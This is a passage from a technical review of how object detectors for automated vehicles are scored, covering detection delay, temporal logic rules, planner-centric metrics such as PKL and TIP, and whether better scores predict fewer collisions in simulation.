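Suppose a recording shows someone stepping out from behind a van 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The camera records ten frames a second, so the person is visible in 20 frames. Two detectors each miss eight of these frames, so both have a miss rate of 40%. One finds the person in the first frame and misses eight scattered later ones, which leaves the car enough room to stop. The other misses the first eight frames and finds the person at 18 m. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, the car hits the person at about 32 km/h.

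*CaTDet* (2018) measures this difference as mean delay, the number of frames between an object's first appearance and its first detection:

mean delay = sum of (first frame detected − first frame visible) / number of objects

Lowering the confidence threshold shortens the delay but adds false positives, so *CaTDet* sets each detector's threshold to give them all the same precision. A tester also needs a rule for people the detector never finds. Leaving them out would give a detector a better score for missing someone completely than for finding them late.

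In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) used a related measure, average delay, to test a wide range of video detectors on clips they had selected for complex movements. Most of the methods greatly increased the delay while keeping average precision almost unchanged. The clips were general video and the detectors are now old, but average precision still ignores frame order, so a new detector could also have a much longer delay with almost the same average precision.

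A one-second delay in detecting a person does no harm if the person is 100 m away, so the first frame in which the person is visible is not always the right point from which to measure delay for braking. Volk and colleagues measure it from when an object enters the safe distance, and they tolerate a delay of 0.1 seconds. Beyond that, the delay factor falls linearly to zero, which it reaches when the delay equals the car's braking time. For a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s², a one-second delay still leaves 56% of the score, although the car has travelled 15 m.

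Any of these calculations can leave out the time the detector needs to process an image. *CaTDet* measures delay in frames and doesn't account for how many frames the camera records per second. Streaming accuracy includes processing time by comparing, at each moment, the detector's latest finished output with the current positions of objects, which may have moved since the image was recorded.

If a car is moving at 15 m/s and its detector takes half a second per image, a box that correctly placed a pedestrian 30 m ahead is 7.5 m off by the time it is ready. That exceeds even the loosest nuScenes limit of 4 m. If the detector takes 50 milliseconds, the error is 0.75 m and the box matches at three of the four limits. The software can correct for most of this error by shifting the box to account for the car's movement, provided it knows when the camera took the image. This correction raises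 streaming accuracy but not the score on a normal offline test.

### Classes that flicker

A detector can find a pedestrian in every frame and still give the planner poor information. For example, if it alternates between labeling the person a pedestrian and a cyclist, the person's predicted path may change with each switch.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a language for writing rules that a perception system's output should satisfy. One rule, which the paper motivates with the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, requires a detector to classify each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A program checks the recorded output against the rule and finds where the detector breaks it.

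In a KITTI sequence, the detector SqueezeDet classifies a person as a cyclist, then as a pedestrian two frames (0.08 seconds) later. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count this as a violation, which it is if the first class must stay fixed, but not if the detector has a full second to reach the correct class. The requirement, as worded in English, allows both readings, so the tester has to choose one when writing it as a logical formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest a looser rule that requires the correct class in at least four out of five frames.

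STPL can express positions as well as times. A rule can require that objects do not jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one point from the laser scanner. Some of these checks need no human labels, so a developer can run them on any amount of recorded driving. The researchers also used STPL to find inconsistent labels in public datasets. Mistakes in those labels would affect every score that relies on them.

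But a detector can be consistently wrong and still pass the class rule. It passes if it calls a pedestrian a lamp post in every frame, or if it never detects the pedestrian at all. With labelled data, a developer could limit persistent misses directly by writing a stricter rule. For instance, the rule could forbid the detector from missing a pedestrian in the car's path for more than three frames in a row once the car is close to its stopping distance.

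### What could validate a weighting

Most of these papers support their weights with examples. The researchers describe a dangerous scene and show that the ordinary score stays high while their own falls. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but any formula that penalises missing nearby objects would pass the same test. The examples provide no evidence that weighting the worst error by a factor of 16 is better than weighting it by a factor of five.

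Many of the numbers are choices. Volk and colleagues set the injury factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps. They called a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", but *EPSM*, which shares two authors with their paper, adapted the same scale and calls that range "bad". Ceccarelli and Montecchi say the developer should choose the limits to suit the application. With 1,500 combinations to pick from, a developer who chose after seeing the results could probably find one that favours their own detector.

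Recordings also contain few dangerous situations on which to test a weighting. Of the 27,973 labelled objects that Bansal and colleagues examined, 952 posed a potential risk of collision and none posed an imminent one. Recordings in which nobody is about to be hit cannot show which missed detections would have led to a collision. Volk's team increased the speeds in their KITTI example, and Gamerdinger's team used simulated accidents.

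Liao and colleagues go further than the others by comparing USC with collisions in simulation. However, they then use that correlation to estimate how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent at an intersection. They start from 5.48 collisions a year, which already assumes that automated vehicles halve the number, and calculate

collisions prevented = 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.8 a year

where 0.8 is an assumed correlation, 5 is a typical spread of scores between detectors, and 7.5 is the gain in percentage points from adding the roadside sensors. The 2.34 is the square root of 5.48, the amount by which the yearly count would vary by chance even if every car had the same detector. It contains no information about how better detection affects collisions, so neither does the result. Liao and colleagues themselves say that the estimate relies on strong assumptions.

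Another possible check is to ask drivers which objects in a scene are important, as an earlier study described by Bansal and colleagues did. Bansal's team considered such ratings too approximate for safety. They also decided against measuring how much each object changes a planner's decisions, because the result would depend on the planner and could mix up avoiding collisions with making progress. But whether a missed pedestrian leads to a failure to brake depends on the car's own planner, so a weighting that ignores the planner can give a high weight to errors that would not have changed the car's path or speed.

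## Planners run on recorded driving

A developer can avoid choosing weights by running a planner twice on the same recorded moment, once with the objects annotators labelled and once with the objects the detector found. If both runs produce the same path and speed, the detector's errors did not change the plan at that moment. A score based on this comparison is called a planner-centric metric.

The simplest version measures how far apart the two planned paths are. Suppose someone is on a crossing 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Given the labelled objects, the planner stops the car at the crossing. Given the output of a detector that misses the person, it keeps the car at speed, 45 m ahead after three seconds, so the two plans end 25 m apart. If the detector instead misses someone on a balcony, the plans are the same and the distance is zero. Schreier and colleagues measured both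 the distance between the ends of the paths and the average distance along them.

### Comparing two maps of future positions

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, compare probabilities instead of single paths. Their planner is a neural network that outputs a map for each of several future moments, giving the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

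PKL = sum over future moments of D(P, Q)

D(P, Q) = sum over cells of P × ln(P / Q)

where P is the map based on the labelled objects and Q the map based on the detected ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the maps are identical, and very large if Q gives almost no probability to a place where P expects the car to be.

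The table applies the formula to one future moment and a road with three cells: before a crossing, on it and past it. The probabilities are invented.

| Situation | P (before, on, past) | Q (before, on, past) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| person crossing, detector misses a parked car nearby | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.003 |
| person crossing, detector misses the person | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.80 |
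| nobody crossing, detector reports a person | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 2.22 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.60) = 1.80. The sum is hundreds of times larger for missing the person than for missing the parked car, although recall counts each as one miss.

The last row swaps the two maps, and the needless stop scores worse than the failure to stop for a pedestrian. PKL measures how much the plan changes, and its formula has no term for hitting anyone.

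### What the PKL planner learned

The planner takes as input a map of crossings, pavements and parking areas, plus the boxes around objects over the past two seconds. It uses a grid of 30 cm cells that extends from 17 m behind the car to 60 m ahead, and predicts the car's position every quarter of a second for four seconds. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million recorded paths, taken from all the labelled cars in the nuScenes training scenes. On 4,135 other paths, its most probable position was on average 1.27 m from where the car went.

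The input has eight layers, three for the map and one for each of five past moments. None appears to encode an object's class, so the planner could distinguish a pedestrian from a car only by the size of the box.

The planner learned to treat nearby objects as more important without being programmed to. When the researchers removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse if the missing vehicles were close to the car or moving fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed about the same whichever five they removed. They also placed a false object, 1 m square, at each point of a grid around the car. The false objects that changed the plan most were largely on the car's most likely path. These results are sensible, but the removal test covered only vehicles.

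PKL also picked out plausible errors by MEGVII, then a leading laser-based detector. In the moment PKL scored worst, MEGVII reported a nonexistent vehicle directly in front of the car, and the planner expected to stop. In the moment it scored best, MEGVII reported several nonexistent pedestrians while the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues add that some tasks, such as running a robotaxi, require accurate detection of people on the pavement even when they don't affect the car's path.

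### The human study

To compare PKL with human judgement, Philion and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw two short animations of the same scene with different artificial errors and chose the one they considered more dangerous. The errors included slightly misplaced boxes, a 5% chance of missing each object, and one false object in every frame. The researchers named the car "Herbie" to encourage workers to empathise with it.

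In 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers sided with PKL over NDS 79% of the time. The researchers had chosen scenes and errors on which the two metrics disagreed, so the 79% doesn't describe typical scenes, where the metrics may agree. About ten workers judged each scene. If they mostly gave the same answer, the study has closer to 75 independent results than 730, and the margin of error is about nine percentage points instead of three.

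NDS was also at a disadvantage because it is defined for a whole dataset, so the researchers had to approximate it for two-second clips. Some workers misunderstood the task. One commented that "Herbie runs into an object", apparently mistaking a false box for a real one. Even those who understood it judged how dangerous the errors looked, and no car drove with either set of detections.

### Every entry in the nuScenes challenge

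In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Two of PKL's three developers took part in the study. A planner needs a single list of objects, so the researchers set each detector's confidence threshold for each class to the value that gave the best F1 score.

The rankings by PKL and by mean average precision (mAP) had a correlation of 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. As with the window tests of 2009, the two scores agreed on which detectors were poor but often ranked the best ones differently. Some of that drop is expected, because small random differences affect a ranking more when the detectors are close together.

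The threshold mattered as much as the choice of detector. Noah, a laser-based entry, had a median PKL of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for MEGVII (lower is better). Raising Noah's threshold for cars to 0.8 increased its PKL to 1.61, although its average precision would be the same.

The next table gives Noah's results under different conditions.

| Moments scored | Median PKL | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.65 | 65% |
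| up to 10 labelled objects | 0.12 | 48% |
| 61 to 70 labelled objects | 1.26 | 67% |
| car stationary | 0.14 | 62% |
| car moving at 2 to 4 m/s | 1.18 | 63% |
| car moving at 10 to 12 m/s | 0.26 | 70% |
| rain | 0.98 | 56% |
| night | 0.25 | 39% |

At intersections, PKL rose slightly, to 0.71, while mAP hardly changed. This is expected of a planner-centric metric, because small detection errors are more likely to change the plan at intersections.

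Noah detected far less at night, yet its PKL improved (fell). Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is simpler at night because there are fewer objects, particularly pedestrians. PKL was also more than four times lower at 10 to 12 m/s than at 2 to 4 m/s, although failing to detect someone in the car's path is much more dangerous at the higher speed. A developer can use PKL to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but a lower PKL at night does not mean that the detector is safer then.

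### Weights from a planning cost

A bad PKL may be due to the planner, since a better planner might cope with the same detection errors. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) raise this objection in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* and add that real vehicles use conventional planners more often than neural ones. They replace the planner with a cost function, the formula whose value a planner tries to minimise. Their function adds up penalties for leaving the lane, ending far from the goal, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users.

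The researchers learned the size of each penalty from human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. They then calculated how much the cost would change if an object moved slightly. This sensitivity, g, becomes the object's weight:

weighted error = average over objects of [(1 + g / sum of all g) × ordinary error]

If a detector misplaces two people by 0.5 m each and their sensitivities are 0.9 and 0.1, their weighted errors are 0.95 m and 0.55 m.

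For detection, Ivanovic and Pavone divide the nuScenes matching distance by 1 + g, where g is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 1, the 2 m limit becomes 1 m, so a box 1.9 m to one side of a pedestrian no longer counts as a match. MEGVII's average precision for cars fell under this rule, so some of its position errors involved vehicles that mattered to the plan. In the paper's examples, a group of people crossing and a jaywalker had high sensitivities, while people on the pavement usually had little effect on the plan, even when they were the closest to the car.

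But a person the detector misses completely counts as one miss at any matching distance, whether they are in front of the car or on the pavement.

Sensitivity is also reliable only for small errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the cost of being near an object is 1 divided by its distance in metres. If a detector places an object at 0.9 m instead of 1 m, the sensitivity predicts a change in cost of 0.10, and the true change is 0.11. If it places an object at 2.5 m instead of 2 m, the predicted change is 0.125 and the true change is 0.10. The method therefore ranks the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more.

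### Errors that leave the path unchanged

Li and Yang, of the automated-driving company QCraft, also object to judging a detector by the planned path alone. A planner can choose the right path by a narrow margin, and comparing paths would not show how close it came to choosing another.

Their metric uses the utility that a planner assigns to each possible action, where higher is better. The planner takes the action with the highest utility. The metric, TIP, measures how much the detector's errors reduce the lead of the right action over the alternatives:

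TIP = lowest value, over all alternatives, of (lead with detected objects − lead with true objects)

In this invented example, a pedestrian is in the road and braking is the right action.

| Detector's output | Utility of braking | Utility of driving on | Lead of braking | TIP | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | −5 | −100 | 95 | 0 | brakes |
| person placed at the edge of the car's path | −5 | −20 | 15 | −80 | brakes |
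| person missed | −5 | 0 | −5 | −100 | drives on |

In the middle row, the car brakes as it should, so comparing paths reveals no problem. TIP shows that braking has lost most of its lead over driving on, and that a slightly larger position error could have reversed the choice.

Li and Yang found similar cases in their company's recordings. In one, a slow car was already braking gently when its detector reported a nonexistent vehicle just in front. The error was minor by PKL's measure because the planned path hardly changed, but it was serious by TIP's measure because the planned braking became very abrupt.

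They also asked ten drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors. Where the metrics differed, the drivers agreed with TIP over NDS 82% of the time and over PKL 61%. The drivers were again judging severity by eye, and 61% is a modest majority, especially since TIP's own developers ran the test.

The most practical result was that training a detector longer improved its benchmark score with little effect on what the planner did. Over 15 rounds of training, the detector's NDS tended to rise until the end, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh.

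### Dependence on the planner

The same detection error can have different consequences in different cars. Li and Yang simulated two cars travelling at 14 m/s that fail to detect a stationary obstacle. One brakes at up to 4 m/s² for comfort and needs about 30 m to stop, while the other brakes at up to 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m. For the car with gentler braking, missing the obstacle at 30 m gets a worse TIP score than missing it at 20 or 25 m, because at 20 or 25 m the car would hit the obstacle even if the detector found it.

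That rating is questionable if the obstacle is a pedestrian. By the paper's figures, detecting the person at 20 m would reduce the impact speed from 50 to about 32 km/h, assuming the car covers the part of the 30 m not needed for braking before the brakes engage. The metric will undervalue that detection unless the planner's utility function accounts for impact speed.

Every planner-centric metric has some form of this problem. PKL is zero whenever the detector is perfect, even if the planner would then run someone over. If a planner ignored pedestrians altogether, every detector would get a perfect score for pedestrians.

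The planners in these studies have less extreme faults:

- The PKL planner doesn't know the car's route, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, it may not know whether to turn left or right at an intersection. Whether a missed person on the side street counts then depends on the planner's guess.
- In another of their tests, a ring of ten false cars 3 m away gave a PKL of 217, but a ring of thirty gave only 179.
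- When Li and Yang applied TIP to the PKL planner, it sometimes planned to reverse, so errors behind the car affected the score. With their own planner, missing a vehicle behind the car had no effect.
- The PKL planner learned from ordinary driving, which contains few emergency manoeuvres. If it has not learned to brake hard for someone who steps into the road, missing that person may hardly change its plan.

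Philion and colleagues claim only that their planner is "good enough" to reflect which errors matter for driving, and say that other designs are possible. Li and Yang reply that depending on a planner is not necessarily a drawback if developers verify the planner first and compare only scores from the same one. They report that their planner had driven 100,000 miles on city streets, whereas the PKL planner's validation covered less than 200 miles of recorded driving. Their planner still needed a human to intervene about once every 111 miles.

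This is a good reply for a company scoring detectors for its own car, because improving detections that the planner ignores will not change what that car does. But the scores are valid only until the planner changes. If the current version ignores people waiting at the kerb, finding them does not raise a detector's score, and a later version that slows down for them may need a different detector. The reply is much weaker for a public leaderboard, whose users have many different planners. Schreier and colleagues found, in simulation with one planner, that planner-centric scores predicted collisions less well than ordinary detection scores did.

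### Fewer planned collisions with a lower detection score

In the studies above, the planner stays fixed while the detector changes. In some newer driving models, the two are trained together. *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes camera images and outputs a path for the car. The model detects other road users, predicts their movements and proposes several paths. It then rejects any path that would lead to a collision if those predictions were right. If the model places someone too far away, it may accept a path it should have rejected.

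In 2026, Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive with EC-IoU as part of the detector's training objective, leaving the rest of the model and the training settings unchanged. EC-IoU is their measure that penalises boxes placed too far from the car. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate | Distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
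| standard | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
| with EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| with EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

NDS fell by about one point, and the collision rate fell by 30%. A team that chose between these models by NDS would have picked the one whose planned paths collided most often.

The absolute numbers are small, however. The 150 validation scenes last 20 seconds each, with two labelled moments per second, which gives about 6,000 labelled moments. If the rate is a share of those moments, it fell from about seven collisions to five. Using ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but all ten use the same scenes, and the results table does not show how much the runs differed.

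The collision rate also combines collisions with all types of road user. EC-IoU makes little difference for objects as small as pedestrians, so most of the gain probably comes from vehicles. The paper's example is a vehicle cutting in.

*InsightDrive* (2025) defines collision rate as how often the car would hit other road users while following its planned path, and *SparseWorld* (2026) lists it among open-loop metrics. The software checks whether the car, following its planned path for the next few seconds, would overlap with the recorded positions of other road users. It then starts the next check from where the human driver actually went, so the car never has to deal with the results of its own plan and small errors cannot build up. Other people don't react to the plan either. If a pedestrian waited at the kerb because the human driver didn't stop, she stays there whatever the model plans.

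*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports that the original SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of encounters in NeuroNCAP, a simulation based on nuScenes scenes in which the car follows the model's plans. That figure is not comparable with the 0.111% from ordinary recordings, because NeuroNCAP deliberately puts the car on a collision course. In the ordinary recordings, a human driver had already kept clear of other people, so a model can avoid nearly all collisions by planning a path close to the driver's.

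## Closed-loop simulation: do better scores mean fewer collisions?

In a closed-loop simulation, the car acts on the detector's output, so it may hit a pedestrian the detector misses. Researchers can therefore run the same simulated car with several detectors and check whether the detectors with better scores lead to fewer collisions. Two studies did this for 3D detectors.

### Sixteen laser detectors in one car

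Schreier and colleagues trained eight designs of laser-based detector for 72 hours each and saved a version of each halfway through training and at the end. All 16 detectors ran with the same tracker, controller and planner (a neural network called PlanT). The simulator supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights, so detection was the main source of differences.

The simulated car drove the 36 routes through six towns in dense traffic with each detector. The researchers calculated Pearson correlations between detection scores and outcomes. A Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table shows absolute values. The 95% ranges come from the usual formula for 16 independent detectors.

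| Score | Correlation with collisions | 95% range | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by distance | 0.955 | 0.87–0.98 | below 0.805 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.75–0.97 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.74–0.97 | 0.805 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.894 | 0.72–0.96 | 0.742 |
| average distance between planned paths | 0.770 | 0.44–0.92 | 0.784 |
| distance between the ends of the paths | 0.653 | 0.23–0.87 | 0.703 |

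Cars with better-scoring detectors had fewer collisions, whichever score the researchers used. NDS and AP differed too little in how well they predicted collisions for the difference to matter. NDS was somewhat better at predicting the Driving Score, partly because of how it matches boxes. The AP in this study required an IoU of 0.7, so a correctly sized box for a person 60 cm deep would fail if it were 11 cm too far away, while NDS allowed an error of 1 m.

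Giving nearby objects more weight produced the closest match with collisions. Schreier and colleagues expected this, since many collisions probably happen when the car fails to detect something directly in front of it. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the Driving Score because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. The collision result is good evidence for the simplest form of safety weighting, but the study did not test the more elaborate formulas described earlier.

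The two planner-centric scores did worst. One likely reason is that they average the difference between two paths over every frame, while a collision may depend on a second or two. They also do not distinguish a needless stop from a failure to stop. Both scores are simple path distances, so the result does not establish how well PKL or TIP would do.

The researchers calculated each detector's scores from its own simulated drive, whereas benchmarks normally test all detectors on the same recordings. If one car had spent ten minutes stuck behind a crashed van, thousands of nearly identical frames would have counted towards its detector's score but not the others'. It is unclear whether this difference raised or lowered the correlations.

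### Twelve camera detectors and a crossing pedestrian

*USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022; published version 2024) simulates a car driving itself from a hand-over zone to a parking space. In every simulation, a pedestrian crosses the driveway in front of the car. If the detector reports an object within braking distance, the car brakes at full force. The researchers ran 100 simulations with each of 12 camera detectors, varying the lighting and the pedestrian's appearance, speed and timing.

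This is a harder test than the one by Schreier's team because it used detection scores from real nuScenes street recordings to predict collisions in a simulated car park.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21–0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43–0.94 |
| average USC | 0.814 | 0.45–0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75–0.98 |

USC checks whether a box covers the object and is no farther away than the object. Liao and colleagues explain the result by the two ways the car failed. In most simulations, the detector found the pedestrian, so the position of the box mattered, which USC measures. In others, it missed the pedestrian completely, which NDS takes into account. This explanation is plausible, but the ranges overlap widely, and the researchers were testing their own metric.

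The 12 detectors were also very similar. Ten are retrained copies of one design, PGD. Five of these had further training with the ordinary objective, and their NDS averaged 50.7%. The other five were trained with an objective that rewards boxes for containing the whole object, and they averaged 50.9%. It would be hard to tell whether such small differences in detection score affect collisions, because with 100 simulations per detector, one that causes a collision 20% of the time could easily record anything from 12% to 28%.

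The gain in USC came mostly from objects other than pedestrians. Compared with ordinary retraining, the safety objective raised average USC by 2.9 percentage points but pedestrian USC by only 0.3 points. Cars and trucks gained about one point each, so other classes must have improved much more. Better boxes around those objects cannot have prevented collisions with pedestrians crossing the driveway. The correlation may partly reflect something else the better-scoring detectors had in common.

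The effect of a position error also depends on speed. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 10 km/h stops in about 2 m. If the detector places a person 50 cm too far away, the error is a quarter of the stopping distance. At 54 km/h, the same error is about 2% of the stopping distance. Accurate boxes may therefore prevent more collisions in a car park than on a main road, where detecting the person early matters more.

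The correlations also leave out needless braking. A detector that often reported nonexistent objects would do well on collisions because the car would stop before it reached the pedestrian. The Driving Score used by Schreier and colleagues penalises this indirectly, because a car that keeps stopping may not finish its route.

Neither study compares pedestrian-detection scores with pedestrian collisions. Schreier's team counts collisions of all kinds, and Liao's team correlates pedestrian collisions with scores averaged over many classes. The original nuScenes results showed that two detectors can have almost the same mAP even when one finds pedestrians far better than the other.

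### High correlations and wrong rankings

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a developer who chooses the detector with the best score may not get the one that causes the fewest collisions. The next table illustrates this with eight invented detectors and the collisions each causes on the same simulated routes.

| Detector | AP | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40 |
| B | 38% | 34 |
| C | 45% | 29 |
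| D | 52% | 22 |
| E | 60% | 14 |
| F | 62% | 17 |
| G | 64% | 12 |
| H | 66% | 15 |

The correlation between AP and collisions is 0.98 (ignoring the sign) across all eight detectors, but 0.12 among the best four. H has the highest AP but causes more collisions than E or G. The high overall correlation comes from the difference between poor detectors and good ones, which is clear without a simulation.

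Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in a narrower group is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. The table applies this to the 0.903 that Schreier's team found for AP. The last column gives the chance that, of two detectors picked at random, the one with the higher AP has fewer collisions, assuming normally distributed values.

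| Spread of AP compared with the 16 detectors | Correlation | Higher AP means fewer collisions |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.90 | 86% |
| half | 0.72 | 76% |
| a quarter | 0.47 | 65% |
| a tenth | 0.21 | 57% |

Schreier and colleagues deliberately widened the spread by including eight detectors trained for only half as long. That was sensible for a first test, because with too little variation they might have found nothing. But a team choosing between two fully trained detectors a point or two apart is probably closer to the bottom of the table, where AP does little better than chance.

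The 16 detectors provide less evidence than 16 separate designs would, because two copies of the same design share many weaknesses. With only eight independent detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 would be 0.55 to 0.98.

Each study also used only one planner. PlanT received an object only after four frames of tracking, and the parking car braked for any object within a fixed range. A planner that slows near crossings whether or not anyone is visible would have fewer collisions when paired with a poor detector, so the choice of detector would matter less. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one planner and say that others might rely on different information about objects.

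### One detector at three resolutions

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied only the image resolution, running the camera detector YOLOv8s on images 320, 512 and 960 pixels wide. The simulated car followed a fixed route, and a simple controller braked for objects in its path. The test used 155 braking scenarios from Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes that each contain a dangerous situation. They ran each scenario three times, for a total of 465 runs.

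| Version | Required braking missed, per run | Needless hard braking, per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| 320 pixels, plus sharper crops chosen by the planner | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The last column converts the paper's percentages into counts. Tripling the image width cut missed braking by a quarter. Preventable collisions did not fall steadily, and the differences between seven, eight and five could easily be due to chance, because such collisions were so rare that even 465 runs are too few to tell the three resolutions apart. Missed braking is far more common, so fewer runs are needed to detect a difference.

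The version in the bottom row processes most of the image at low resolution. The software places imaginary objects at different points on the road and calculates whether each would change the car's action. It then examines at higher resolution only the areas where an unseen object would change that action, along with the detections the current action depends on. This version needed about a fifth as many pixels as the 960-pixel version and had fewer cases of unnecessary braking. A detection score for the whole image would probably rank it lower, because every small, distant person missed in the low-resolution areas would count against it.

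Bench2Drive routes are about 150 m long, so four needless hard-braking events per run means one roughly every 40 m. A car that brakes that often rarely travels fast enough for long enough to hit anyone, so false alarms partly explain its low collision count. The paper also counts collisions with all kinds of road users together, with no separate figure for pedestrians.

### Scores for planned paths

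End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path. Researchers usually score that path on recordings, often by its average distance from the path of a human or expert driver. Schreier and colleagues report that two studies, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) in the CARLA simulator and Dauner and colleagues (2023) in nuPlan, found little or no correlation between the accuracy of a model's predictions and how well it drove. For lane keeping, one study concluded that tests on recordings could not replace closed-loop safety tests, but a later replication with better methods found a closer relation between the two.

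Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the model that scored best on recordings in the 2023 nuPlan challenge drove poorly in simulation. Dauner's team attributed the gap to errors that build up, other road users who do not react, and situations unlike those in the training data.

The distance from the expert's path remains a poor predictor of the Driving Score. For seven newer models, Wang's team reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, though the values in the paper's own table give −0.14. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance is better, but with seven models neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

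*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compiles Bench2Drive results that show how large the mismatch can be. The model UniAD-Base planned paths that were on average 0.73 m from the expert's, but it succeeded in only 22% of emergency-braking scenarios. TCP-traj's paths were farther from the expert's, at 1.70 m on average, yet it succeeded in 52%.

### A better path score with a weak collision term

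NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, uses recordings of real streets but no longer asks how closely a model imitates the human driver. A simulated car follows each planned path for four seconds while everyone else moves as recorded. The benchmark then calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure makes the whole score 0. TTC measures whether the car always stays at least one second from a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

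Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with Driving Scores on Bench2Drive for eight models. The last row gives the rank correlation of each column with the Driving Score.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Collision term (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
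| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| *Correlation* | *0.90* | *0.45* | *0.83* | |

The NAVSIM score predicts the Driving Score well, even though one is based on real streets and the other on simulated ones. The collision term is a much worse predictor, but the data do not show that avoiding collisions on recordings is only weakly related to avoiding them in simulation.

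The collision term hardly varies, with six of the eight models scoring between 98.1 and 98.6. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 scenes, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so the order of those six models is largely due to chance. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

The Driving Score also measures much more than collisions. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and hits nobody. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the drivable-area and progress terms, which contain no information about collisions, predicts the Driving Score as well as the full formula does, with a correlation of 0.90.

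SafeDrive has a large effect on the result. It has by far the best collision term but only the fifth-best Driving Score, and without it the correlation for the collision term would be 0.67. Wang's team attributes this gap to the simulation penalising SafeDrive for excessive caution. But according to their own paper, the Bench2Drive protocol used for these scores reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the Driving Score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both had better Driving Scores. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points, which might explain some of the gap but not all of it.

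The iPad model has published scores on both benchmarks but is not among the eight. It scored 91.7 on NAVSIM, with a collision term of 98.6, and had a Driving Score of 65.0. Adding it would lower the NAVSIM score's correlation from 0.90 to 0.83 and the collision term's from 0.45 to 0.35.

The same paper's NAVSIM results illustrate how much depends on planning. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, received the true positions of all objects instead of having to detect them. It scored 94.6 on the collision term, the lowest in the table, while every model that relied on cameras or laser scanners scored at least 97.2.

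### Twenty versions of one model

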